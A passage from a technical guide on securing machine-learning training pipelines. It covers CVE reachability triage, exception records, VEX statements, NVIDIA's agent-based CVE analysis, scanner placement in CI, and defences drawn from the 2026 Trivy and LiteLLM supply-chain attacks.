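The reachability step contains a mistake. Three of the 18 findings in "uncalled" functions are in Pillow's TIFF decoder. The team set them aside because every scraped file has a name ending in `.jpg`. But Pillow chooses a decoder by looking at a file's contents, not its name, so a malicious TIFF file called `cat.jpg` would reach the vulnerable code. The team can prevent this by naming the formats it expects:

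```python
image = Image.open(path, formats=["JPEG"])
```

The mistake may do no harm here, because the team is upgrading Pillow anyway and the new version may fix the TIFF flaws too. If those three had been the only Pillow findings, the team would have kept the old version.

### The case for patching everything

That mistake is one argument for skipping the assessment and installing every available update. Whenever a team sets a finding aside, it relies on a judgement that could be wrong, and the public scores aren't good enough to catch the errors.

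The decision to set findings aside can also become wrong later. A colleague may reuse the training image for a web demonstration, which exposes the network services the team had ignored. Someone may add a second data source with different file types. The scanner will keep hiding the findings unless somebody remembers why the team set them aside.

Small risks also add up. If each of the 230 findings independently has a 0.2% chance of exploitation somewhere in the next month, the probability that attackers will exploit at least one is 1 − 0.998²³⁰, or about 37%. Attackers are also getting faster. CISA's reasons for the new directive included AI's effect on the number of flaws people find and the time left to fix them, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

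Assessing the 230 findings at ten minutes each would take about 38 hours. If 118 of the 150 fixable findings are in Ubuntu packages, assessing those 118 would take almost 20 hours, while a single rebuild and test run could remove them all.

The argument is convincing for updates that take little work and are easy to reverse, which include most operating-system package updates. It is much weaker for PyTorch and CUDA, because one update can take days to test, and it does not apply to the 80 flaws that have no fix. A sensible policy is to rebuild first, without debating individual findings, and then rank whatever is left. In the example, this would leave the team with 112 findings to assess instead of 230.

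### Why upgrades are hard in a training stack

In NVIDIA's *Applying Generative AI for CVE Analysis at an Enterprise Scale*, the company calls upgrading a package for every CVE unrealistic, partly because one upgrade can break other packages. Training stacks have this problem in an acute form, because several versions have to match:

- The GPU driver must be new enough for the CUDA version. It belongs to the host, so a user of a shared cluster usually can't upgrade it.
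- Each `torch` wheel works with a particular CUDA version.
- Compiled extensions normally work only with the `torch` version they were built for, so the team has to rebuild them, and their code may need changes.
- New CUDA versions drop support for old GPUs.

The example project needs at least `torch` 2.10.0 to fix both known flaws in `torch.load`. The newest version, 2.14, also fixes them, but the standard wheels have come with CUDA 13.0 since version 2.11, which may require a new driver. Version 2.10.0 is therefore the easier upgrade if the cluster's administrators are slow to update the machines.

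An upgrade can also change training results without causing any error. Computers round the result of each floating-point addition, so the order of addition matters. In the 32-bit format common in training, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) equals 0. A new version of a GPU library may add the same numbers in a different order. The differences are usually tiny at first, but they can grow over thousands of training steps. PyTorch doesn't guarantee identical results across releases, even with the same random seed.

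This matters most for a run that has already lasted several weeks. If the team upgrades halfway through and the model gets worse, nobody can easily tell whether the data or the new software caused it. The saved state may also fail to load in the new version.

To test an upgrade, a team can run a short job several times on both the old and new images, using different random seeds. If results differ between the images no more than they differ between runs on the same image, the upgrade is probably safe. The test should also save a checkpoint on the old image and resume from it on the new one.

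If the newest version doesn't work, there are several alternatives.

| Option | When it makes sense | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the package | The job doesn't use it | Someone may add it back later |
| Install the earliest fixed version | The newest one needs a new driver | It may lack later fixes |
| Use a patched build of the old version | The code can't move to a new release | The team depends on the supplier |
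| Avoid the vulnerable function | A safer one exists, such as safetensors | Scanners will still report the flaw |
| Isolate the job | No fix exists | It limits the damage but doesn't prevent the attack |
| Wait until the run ends | The run is nearly over and the risk is low | The job stays exposed until then |

An easy first step in the original example is to remove unused packages. `train.py` uses neither Ray nor Pillow, so the team can probably delete both from `requirements.txt` once it has removed `trust_remote_code`. This gets rid of every finding in the two packages without an upgrade.

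### What an exception record should contain

If a team decides to leave a flaw in place, it should write down why and for how long. The record below is for a job that has already adopted the repaired version of `train.py` but still runs `torch` 2.5.1:

```yaml
finding: CVE-2025-32434
component: torch 2.5.1
image: sha256:<digest of the image>
covers: training run 001 only
reason: An upgrade would change the results of a run in progress
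true_only_if:
  - The job loads only checkpoints that it wrote itself
  - Only the job's account can write to checkpoints/
evidence: Folder permissions, checked on 2026-12-05
protection: No internet access; the data disk is read-only
repair: torch 2.10.0 in the next image
owner: A. Example
approved_by: B. Example
expires: 2027-01-20
review_early_if:
  - CISA adds the flaw to its list
  - The run has to load a checkpoint from elsewhere
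```

The conditions under `true_only_if` matter most because a later reader can check them, unlike a phrase such as "low risk" or "internal system". The record should name one image and one run, since the same flaw could be dangerous in another job that loads strangers' checkpoints. The expiry date forces a new decision even if everyone has forgotten the old one.

### VEX statuses and justifications

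An exception record is for the team's own use, but a VEX statement puts part of the same information in a form that scanners and other organizations can read. Each statement has one of four statuses, and the SBOM format CycloneDX has its own terms for them.

| Status | Meaning | CycloneDX term |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | Attackers can't exploit the flaw in this product | `not_affected` or `false_positive` |
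| Affected | The product needs a fix or other protection | `exploitable` |
| Fixed | This version contains a fix | `resolved` |
| Under investigation | Nobody has decided yet | `in_triage` |

"Not affected" should come with a reason. NVIDIA's tool, described below, uses ten standard reasons based on the CycloneDX ones. These are the most relevant to training:

| Justification | Example |
|---|---|
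| `false_positive` | The scanner confused two packages with similar names |
| `code_not_present` | The build left out the vulnerable decoder |
| `code_not_reachable` | `train.py` never opens an image |
| `requires_configuration` | The flaw needs a dashboard that nobody has turned on |
| `requires_dependency` | The flaw is in a Java file and the image has no Java |
| `requires_environment` | The flaw affects only Windows |
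| `perimeter_protected` | A firewall blocks the port |

The other three cover protection by the compiler, the running system, or some other safeguard. Some reasons last longer than others. `code_not_present` stays true as long as the image is the same, but `perimeter_protected` can become false when an administrator changes one firewall rule, even if the image stays the same.

For the original example, a CycloneDX statement about Pillow might include this:

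```json
{
  "id": "CVE-2023-4863",
  "analysis": {
    "state": "not_affected",
    "justification": "code_not_reachable",
    "detail": "train.py opens no images and runs no remote code."
  },
  "affects": [{ "ref": "pkg:pypi/pillow@10.0.0" }]
}
```

This statement would be wrong for the image classifier, even though that job has the same Pillow version. Anyone who receives a VEX file must therefore check which product it describes.

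A file from TuxCare, which sells patched versions of old software, shows how this can go wrong. It covers 12 CVEs in `torch` 1.13.1 and marks eight as exploitable, three as resolved and one as a false positive. One of the three marked resolved is CVE-2025-32434, which is still present in the ordinary version 1.13.1 from PyPI because the PyTorch project fixed it only in 2.6.0. The statement presumably refers to TuxCare's own build, but the file uses the ordinary package's identifier, `pkg:pypi/torch@1.13.1`. A team that applied the file to an ordinary copy would hide a critical flaw from its scan reports.

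### NVIDIA's workflow for assessing CVEs

NVIDIA publishes a system of four AI agents that investigates findings in a container image and drafts the VEX result. It is similar to the language-model triage of code findings, but it works on known vulnerabilities and can read every file in the image. According to NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Analysis for Container Security*, it works as follows:

1. A person or a scanner supplies a list of CVE or GitHub advisory identifiers and the name of an image. The system doesn't include a scanner of its own.
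2. The system downloads the image and unpacks its files.
3. The first agent searches NVD, GitHub, OSV and suppliers' websites. It writes a report on the affected versions, the vulnerable functions, the possible attacks and the available fixes.
4. The second agent looks up public information about the image and then examines the files themselves. It lists the dependencies, the programs that start with the container and any security controls. Teams can turn off the web search for private images.
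5. The third agent compares the two reports. Fixed checks come first, to establish whether the package is present, whether its version is vulnerable and whether the Linux distribution has backported a fix. If these don't settle the matter, a language model traces whether the job can reach the vulnerable code and whether an attacker's data can get there.
6. This agent gives one of six verdicts: not applicable, environment isolated, not reachable, mitigated, conditionally exploitable or exploitable.
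7. The fourth agent follows a fixed flowchart to turn the verdict into a VEX status and justification. If the analysis is incomplete, the status is "unknown".
8. A security analyst reviews the reports before anyone uses the result.

The flowchart has an optional relaxed mode that favours answers such as `code_not_reachable` over `vulnerable`. This produces shorter lists, but leaving it off is safer for a training image because reachability is the hardest thing to establish in Python.

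Reading the files directly improves on the earlier version. According to NVIDIA (2024), that version skipped the investigation if the SBOM listed no vulnerable package. It could therefore dismiss a flaw in a vendored library just because the SBOM was incomplete.

NVIDIA provides a benchmark with the current version, but the page describing it gives no accuracy results. The company's best-known figure, a 9.3-fold speedup, is for the 2024 version, which took 2,842 seconds to assess 20 CVEs one after another and 305 seconds to assess them in parallel. This compares two ways of running the same software, so it doesn't measure how much faster the system is than a person or how often it is right.

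*LLM agents for vulnerability identification and verification of CVEs*, by ZeMicheal, Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA, compared the older system's verdicts with those of human analysts on 35 CVEs in one of NVIDIA's own containers. The system agreed with the analysts on whether a flaw was exploitable in 75.7% of cases and on the exact VEX justification in 54.0%. When it called a flaw exploitable, it was right 92.9% of the time.

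Those percentages suggest that most of the system's errors were exploitable flaws it had cleared. No whole number out of 35 gives 75.7%, but 28 out of 37 does, which would mean nine errors. A precision of 92.9% fits 13 correct out of 14, or 26 out of 28. Only one or two of the nine errors would then be false alarms, and the other seven or eight would be missed flaws. At least a third of its "not exploitable" verdicts would have been wrong.

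The analysts often disagreed with each other, so their verdicts were an imperfect standard too. The system also ran on Llama 3 models, which are far weaker than current ones. They had trouble recognizing that version 1.9.1 comes before 1.10, so the researchers gave them a separate tool for comparing versions. The current system may well be much more accurate, but a team would have to measure that for itself.

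The 13 findings on the invented short list and the three the team wrongly set aside would make a useful first test. A system that clears the TIFF flaws because the file names end in `.jpg` has made the same mistake as the team. Its "exploitable" verdicts could still help the team decide what to fix first, but a person should check every finding it clears.

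## Placing the scans in the build pipeline and protecting the scanners

A team can check its code and images at five points between a researcher's laptop and the cluster. The early checks are quick and their findings are easy to fix, but they cover only part of the stack and people can skip them. Later checks cover more of what the job will run, but problems found there take longer to fix.

| Point | What runs | What it may block |
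|---|---|---|
| Before a commit | Secrets scan and a few code rules, on changed files | A likely credential |
| On a proposed change | Code scan, and SCA on the lock file | A new finding from a short list of rules |
| At image build | Image scan, with the SBOM saved | A live credential, known malware, or an urgent flaw that has a fix |
| At job submission | A check of the image's scan record | An image without a recent scan, or with an expired exception |
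| Daily, on stored images | Saved SBOMs against new advisories | New jobs on that image |

The first check is a hook, a script that Git runs before it records a commit. This is a good point to scan for secrets such as keys because they have not yet entered the repository's history. The scan should finish within a few seconds, and the server has to repeat it because anyone can skip the hook with `git commit --no-verify`.

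On a proposed change, it works better to block on named rules than on severity, because Bandit rates unsafe checkpoint loading as only medium. This command covers unsafe YAML loading, shell commands, `torch.load` and unpinned model downloads:

```bash
bandit -r . -t B506,B602,B614,B615 -b bandit-baseline.json
```

The scanner exits with an error if it finds anything that is not in the baseline, and the build system can treat that error as a failed check. Findings already in the baseline can go into a report. A change that edits the baseline or adds a suppression should need a second reviewer, or people will use such changes to bypass the check.

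The submission check should only look up the image's digest, the date of its last scan and any exceptions, because scanning several gigabytes at that point would delay every job. An admission controller can do the lookup on Kubernetes, and a job-submission plugin can do it on Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters.

Matching a stored SBOM to new advisories takes seconds and doesn't require the image:

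```bash
for sbom in sboms/*.json; do
  grype "sbom:$sbom" -o json > "results/$(date -I)-$(basename "$sbom")"
done
```

A new advisory should not stop a running job automatically, because the flaw may be unreachable and the job's owner can judge that within a day. But if a scan finds malware, the team should stop the job and isolate the machine at once, since the malware may be stealing credentials.

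### A policy for exploratory code and one for long runs

The time limits below are starting points for a team to adjust.

| Check | Exploratory code | Long runs and released models |
|---|---|---|
| Live credential or known malware | Block | Block |
| New unsafe loading or remote code | Warn | Block until a second person approves |
| Urgent flaw with a fix | Warn, then block after a week | Block |
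| Other known flaws | Weekly report | Fix or write an exception before the start |
| Package versions | Any that are at least three days old | Hashed lock file only |
| Image scan | Less than 30 days old | Less than 7 days old, for the exact digest |
| Scanner fails to run | Allow and notify | Block |

Researchers may change an experiment twenty times a day and throw most of it away. If a scanner blocks them over an `eval` in a plotting script, some will move the work to a laptop or a hosted notebook where no scan runs. A looser policy for exploratory jobs is acceptable only if those jobs can't reach publishing credentials or the weights of released models, and can't write to folders that long runs read. If a long run has to start from an exploratory checkpoint, someone should first convert the checkpoint to safetensors.

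Delaying the start of a six-week run by a day to upgrade a package matters little. The same upgrade in week three could change the results, and an attacker could use a stolen credential for the whole run. If the model is released, the team should keep the commit, lock file, image digest and SBOM for as long as anyone uses it, so that they can quickly check whether the job included a package later found to be malicious.

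### What official guidance asks for

The most relevant official document is NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), usually called SP 800-218A. Dual-use foundation models are large general-purpose models that could also be used for dangerous purposes. The document adds AI-specific practices and recommendations to version 1.1 of NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), so a team needs both documents. NIST intends it for organizations that produce AI models, build systems on them, or acquire those systems.

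SSDF 1.1 recommends that producers analyse their code for vulnerabilities, check the components they acquire, separate and protect their development environments, record what each release contains, and keep looking for flaws after release. The five checks above cover much of this. The framework describes outcomes and lets producers choose the scanner and blocking threshold, so running a particular tool doesn't show that a team has followed it. Records of what the team scanned, found and decided are better evidence.

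NIST wrote SP 800-218A under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* project page still listed the document as final in May 2026.

NIST's draft *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025) adds two practices, one on continuously improving security processes (PO.6) and one on robust, reliable software updates (PS.4), according to slides from NIST. NIST planned to publish the final version by the end of March 2026, but in May its project page still listed version 1.1 as final.

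### The attack of March 2026

Many projects run Trivy, Aqua Security's image scanner, through GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated builds. A workflow is a list of steps, each of which can call a published "action" by name and version tag. As in a model repository, anyone with write access to the action's repository can move a tag to different code.

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub Actions setup in late February and stole a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some old ones still worked. The replacement took a few days, during which the attackers could have used a valid token to steal the new secrets, according to the advisory text reproduced by the security company Mondoo.

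At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers moved nearly all the version tags of `trivy-action`, and all seven of `setup-trivy`, to malicious code. Aqua's timeline gives 76 of 77 `trivy-action` tags, while its technical description gives 75. *Trivy github actions repo compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026), an early notice, gives 75 of 76. Almost every workflow that named a tag ran the new code, even though its owner had changed nothing. The attackers copied the names, dates and messages of the original commits. They also published a malicious Trivy program as version 0.69.4.

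The altered action was a 204-line script. The first half stole credentials and the second half ran the normal scan, so users saw the report they expected. On GitHub's machines, the script searched the memory of the build process for secrets. On machines that teams ran themselves, it looked in more than 50 places for SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and similar files. The script then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled Aqua's.

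The malicious program was available for a little over three hours and the altered `trivy-action` for about twelve. The attackers regained access and, on 22 March, published two more malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub. *Critical Supply Chain Compromise in Trivy Ecosystem* (2026), a government advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council, also lists programs, actions and container images among the affected items.

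LiteLLM, a Python package that gives programs a single interface to many companies' language models, was one of the projects that ran Trivy in its build system. A training team might use LiteLLM to generate examples or grade outputs. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the package's compromise to Trivy, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a token exposed through Trivy. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release process and uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI, followed soon after by version 1.82.8.

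Both versions contained a credential stealer in LiteLLM's proxy module. Version 1.82.8 also had a file named `litellm_init.pth`. Python runs the code in such a file every time it starts, as HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains, so a training script could set off the malware without ever importing LiteLLM. Anyone who might have installed this version can search for the file:

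```bash
find / -name "litellm_init.pth" 2>/dev/null
```

LiteLLM says the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, but PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and over 119,000 downloads. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would give only 68,000 installations in 40 minutes, so the longer figure fits the download count better. PyPI also used the longer figure to estimate that 40–50% of installations took the newest version. LiteLLM's official Docker image was not affected because it pinned its dependencies.

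### Running scanners with little access

A scanner reads everything a team wants to protect, and build systems often run it in the same environment as the publishing credentials. Three precautions would have limited the damage in March.

The workflow should name each action by its full commit hash. Aqua warns that GitHub's "Immutable" badge is no substitute, because the badge appeared beside the altered tags too. This workflow runs the earlier Bandit check on a proposed change:

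```yaml
on: pull_request
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  scan:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@<full commit hash>
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - run: |
          python3 -m venv /tmp/scan
          /tmp/scan/bin/pip install --require-hashes -r scanners.lock
          /tmp/scan/bin/bandit -r . \
            -t B506,B602,B614,B615 -b bandit-baseline.json
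```

PyPI advises against the `pull_request_target` trigger, which is hard to use securely. A pinned action can still download an unpinned program when it runs, so the scanner needs its own pin. A scanner that comes as a container image should be pinned by digest rather than by a tag such as `latest`. Pins go out of date, so someone has to update them through an ordinary reviewed change. The scanner's vulnerability database can still update every day.

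The scan should also run without publishing or cloud credentials. In the workflow above, the job has only a token that can read the repository. Trivy can go further and scan an image with no network connection:

```bash
TRIVY='aquasec/trivy@sha256:<digest>'
cache=$(mktemp -d)
docker save example-train -o image.tar

# Network access, but no image
for db in db java-db; do
  docker run --rm -v "$cache:/cache" "$TRIVY" \
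    image --cache-dir /cache --download-$db-only
done

# The image, but no network access
docker run --rm --network none \
  -v "$cache:/cache" -v "$PWD/image.tar:/image.tar:ro" "$TRIVY" \
  image --cache-dir /cache --skip-db-update --skip-java-db-update \
  --offline-scan --format json --input /image.tar > trivy.json
```

A hijacked scanner could still write a false report, but it could not send out what it read. The cache folder is new each time because a malicious program could otherwise hide data there and send it during the next download. Saving the image to a file also means the scanner doesn't need access to Docker's control socket, which would effectively give it full control of the machine. On a team's own build machines, the scan should run under an account with no cloud credentials and no access to the cluster's shared disks.

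Scanning and release should be separate jobs on separate machines. The scanning job passes only its report to the release job, which installs no scanner and checks that the digest it is publishing is the one the report covers. PyPI recommends that the release job use Trusted Publishers, which replaces a long-lived publishing token with a short-lived one. LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted Trusted Publishers after the same attackers hit them.

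### Replacing every exposed secret

Aqua advises anyone who may have run a malicious version to replace every secret that the affected pipeline could access. For a training team, that can include Hugging Face tokens, cloud keys, container registry passwords, and SSH keys for the cluster. Few teams can list all of these from memory, so they need a list made beforehand that shows who can revoke each secret and which jobs will stop working when it is revoked.

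All the old secrets should stop working before anyone issues new ones, and the new ones should come from a machine that the attackers never reached. This interrupts work, perhaps including a long training run. Replacing the secrets gradually avoids the interruption but leaves a gap like the one the Trivy attackers probably used.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces a second attack on LiteLLM to a leaked key. On 27 May, somebody committed a configuration file containing an internal tool's master key to a public repository. The team quickly removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. The attacker then used LiteLLM's build workflows to steal more tokens. On 21 October, LiteLLM's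 own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0.

Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The team had relaxed that rule the same week to speed up releases, although Jensen and Wang note that someone with the owner's token could have removed it anyway. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that Docker tags including `latest` and `main-stable` also pointed to malicious images that day.

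Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that people downloaded the package about 49,000 times and that the attacker was trying out stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of its upload. A plan that takes a week to replace credentials is therefore too slow. After replacing them, someone should test each old key to confirm that the service rejects it. TruffleHog can do this for many types of key.

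### Why matching against advisories comes too late

An SCA scanner reports a malicious release only after somebody has noticed it and published a record that names the version in a database the scanner uses. Until then, the release may look safer than the one it replaces, because older versions have had longer to collect advisories.

PyPI received the first user report about LiteLLM's March releases 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. The advisory reproduced in GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) is dated 25 March, a day after PyPI had quarantined the releases. By then a scan could no longer prevent an installation, but it could find machines and images that still had a malicious version.

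Malware feeds can be faster because they include the results of automated analysis. The OSV (2026) record includes an entry for version 1.82.8 from a package-analysis project of the Open Source Security Foundation, dated 11:15 UTC on 24 March, 36 minutes after the first malicious upload. The combined record, which also draws on other sources, did not import this entry until 26 March. To get the faster warning, a team has to follow the original sources and let a match block installations without waiting for a person.

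Attackers have targeted machine-learning packages other than LiteLLM. LiteLLM reports that a campaign in May put malware into version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the package for using Mistral's models. PyPI has analysed an earlier attack on `ultralytics`, a computer-vision package.

### Defences against malicious releases, and what they cost

A lock file with hashes makes pip reject any file that differs from the one the team chose. A waiting period makes the installer ignore very new releases. One command can apply both to the example project:

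```bash
uv pip compile requirements.txt --generate-hashes --exclude-newer P3D \
  --python-version 3.10 --python-platform x86_64-manylinux_2_28 \
  -o requirements.lock
```

`P3D` means three days. The `Dockerfile` then installs from the result:

```dockerfile
COPY requirements.lock .
RUN pip3 install --require-hashes -r requirements.lock
```

PyPI points out that the output of `pip freeze` is not a lock file in this sense, because it contains no hashes. A hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, so someone who created a lock file during the attack, without the waiting period, would have pinned the malware. Hashes are also inconvenient for research code, because pip doesn't accept packages directly from a Git repository when it checks hashes.

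The two malicious LiteLLM releases of March, the October release and the malicious Telnyx release were each on PyPI for less than four hours, so even a one-day wait would have avoided them. If everybody waited, fewer users would notice problems in new releases, but PyPI also relies on security researchers who regularly scan new packages. The more serious drawback is that waiting also delays security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose package updates, skip the waiting period for these fixes by default. Before making a manual exception, someone should confirm that a published advisory names the new version as the fix, since an attacker could also describe a malicious release as urgent.

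An internal mirror is a team's own copy of the packages it uses. It protects against malicious releases only if new versions need approval or a waiting period, because a mirror that fetches packages on demand will pass on a malicious release immediately and may keep it after PyPI removes it. PyTorch and CUDA packages take up several gigabytes per version, and somebody has to run the server and handle requests. The mirror's logs show which machines installed a bad version, which can save days after an attack. Pip should use the mirror as its only index, because if the public index is also configured, pip may install a newer version from there.

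| Defence | March releases | October release | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier lock file with hashes | Stops them | Stops it | Somebody must keep it current |
| Three-day wait | Stops them | Stops it | Fixes arrive late without an exception |
| Mirror with approval | Stops them if approval takes a few hours | Same | Storage and staff time |
| Malware feed | Helps only after detection | Same | Needs automatic blocking |
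| Signature check | Could help only if the project signs its packages | Does not help | False confidence |

The signature check does not catch the last case because LiteLLM's real pipeline signed the malicious release. For a small team, the lock file and the waiting period give the most protection for the effort, since together they take an afternoon to set up and need no server. A mirror becomes worthwhile when many groups share a cluster and nobody can be sure that all of them use lock files.
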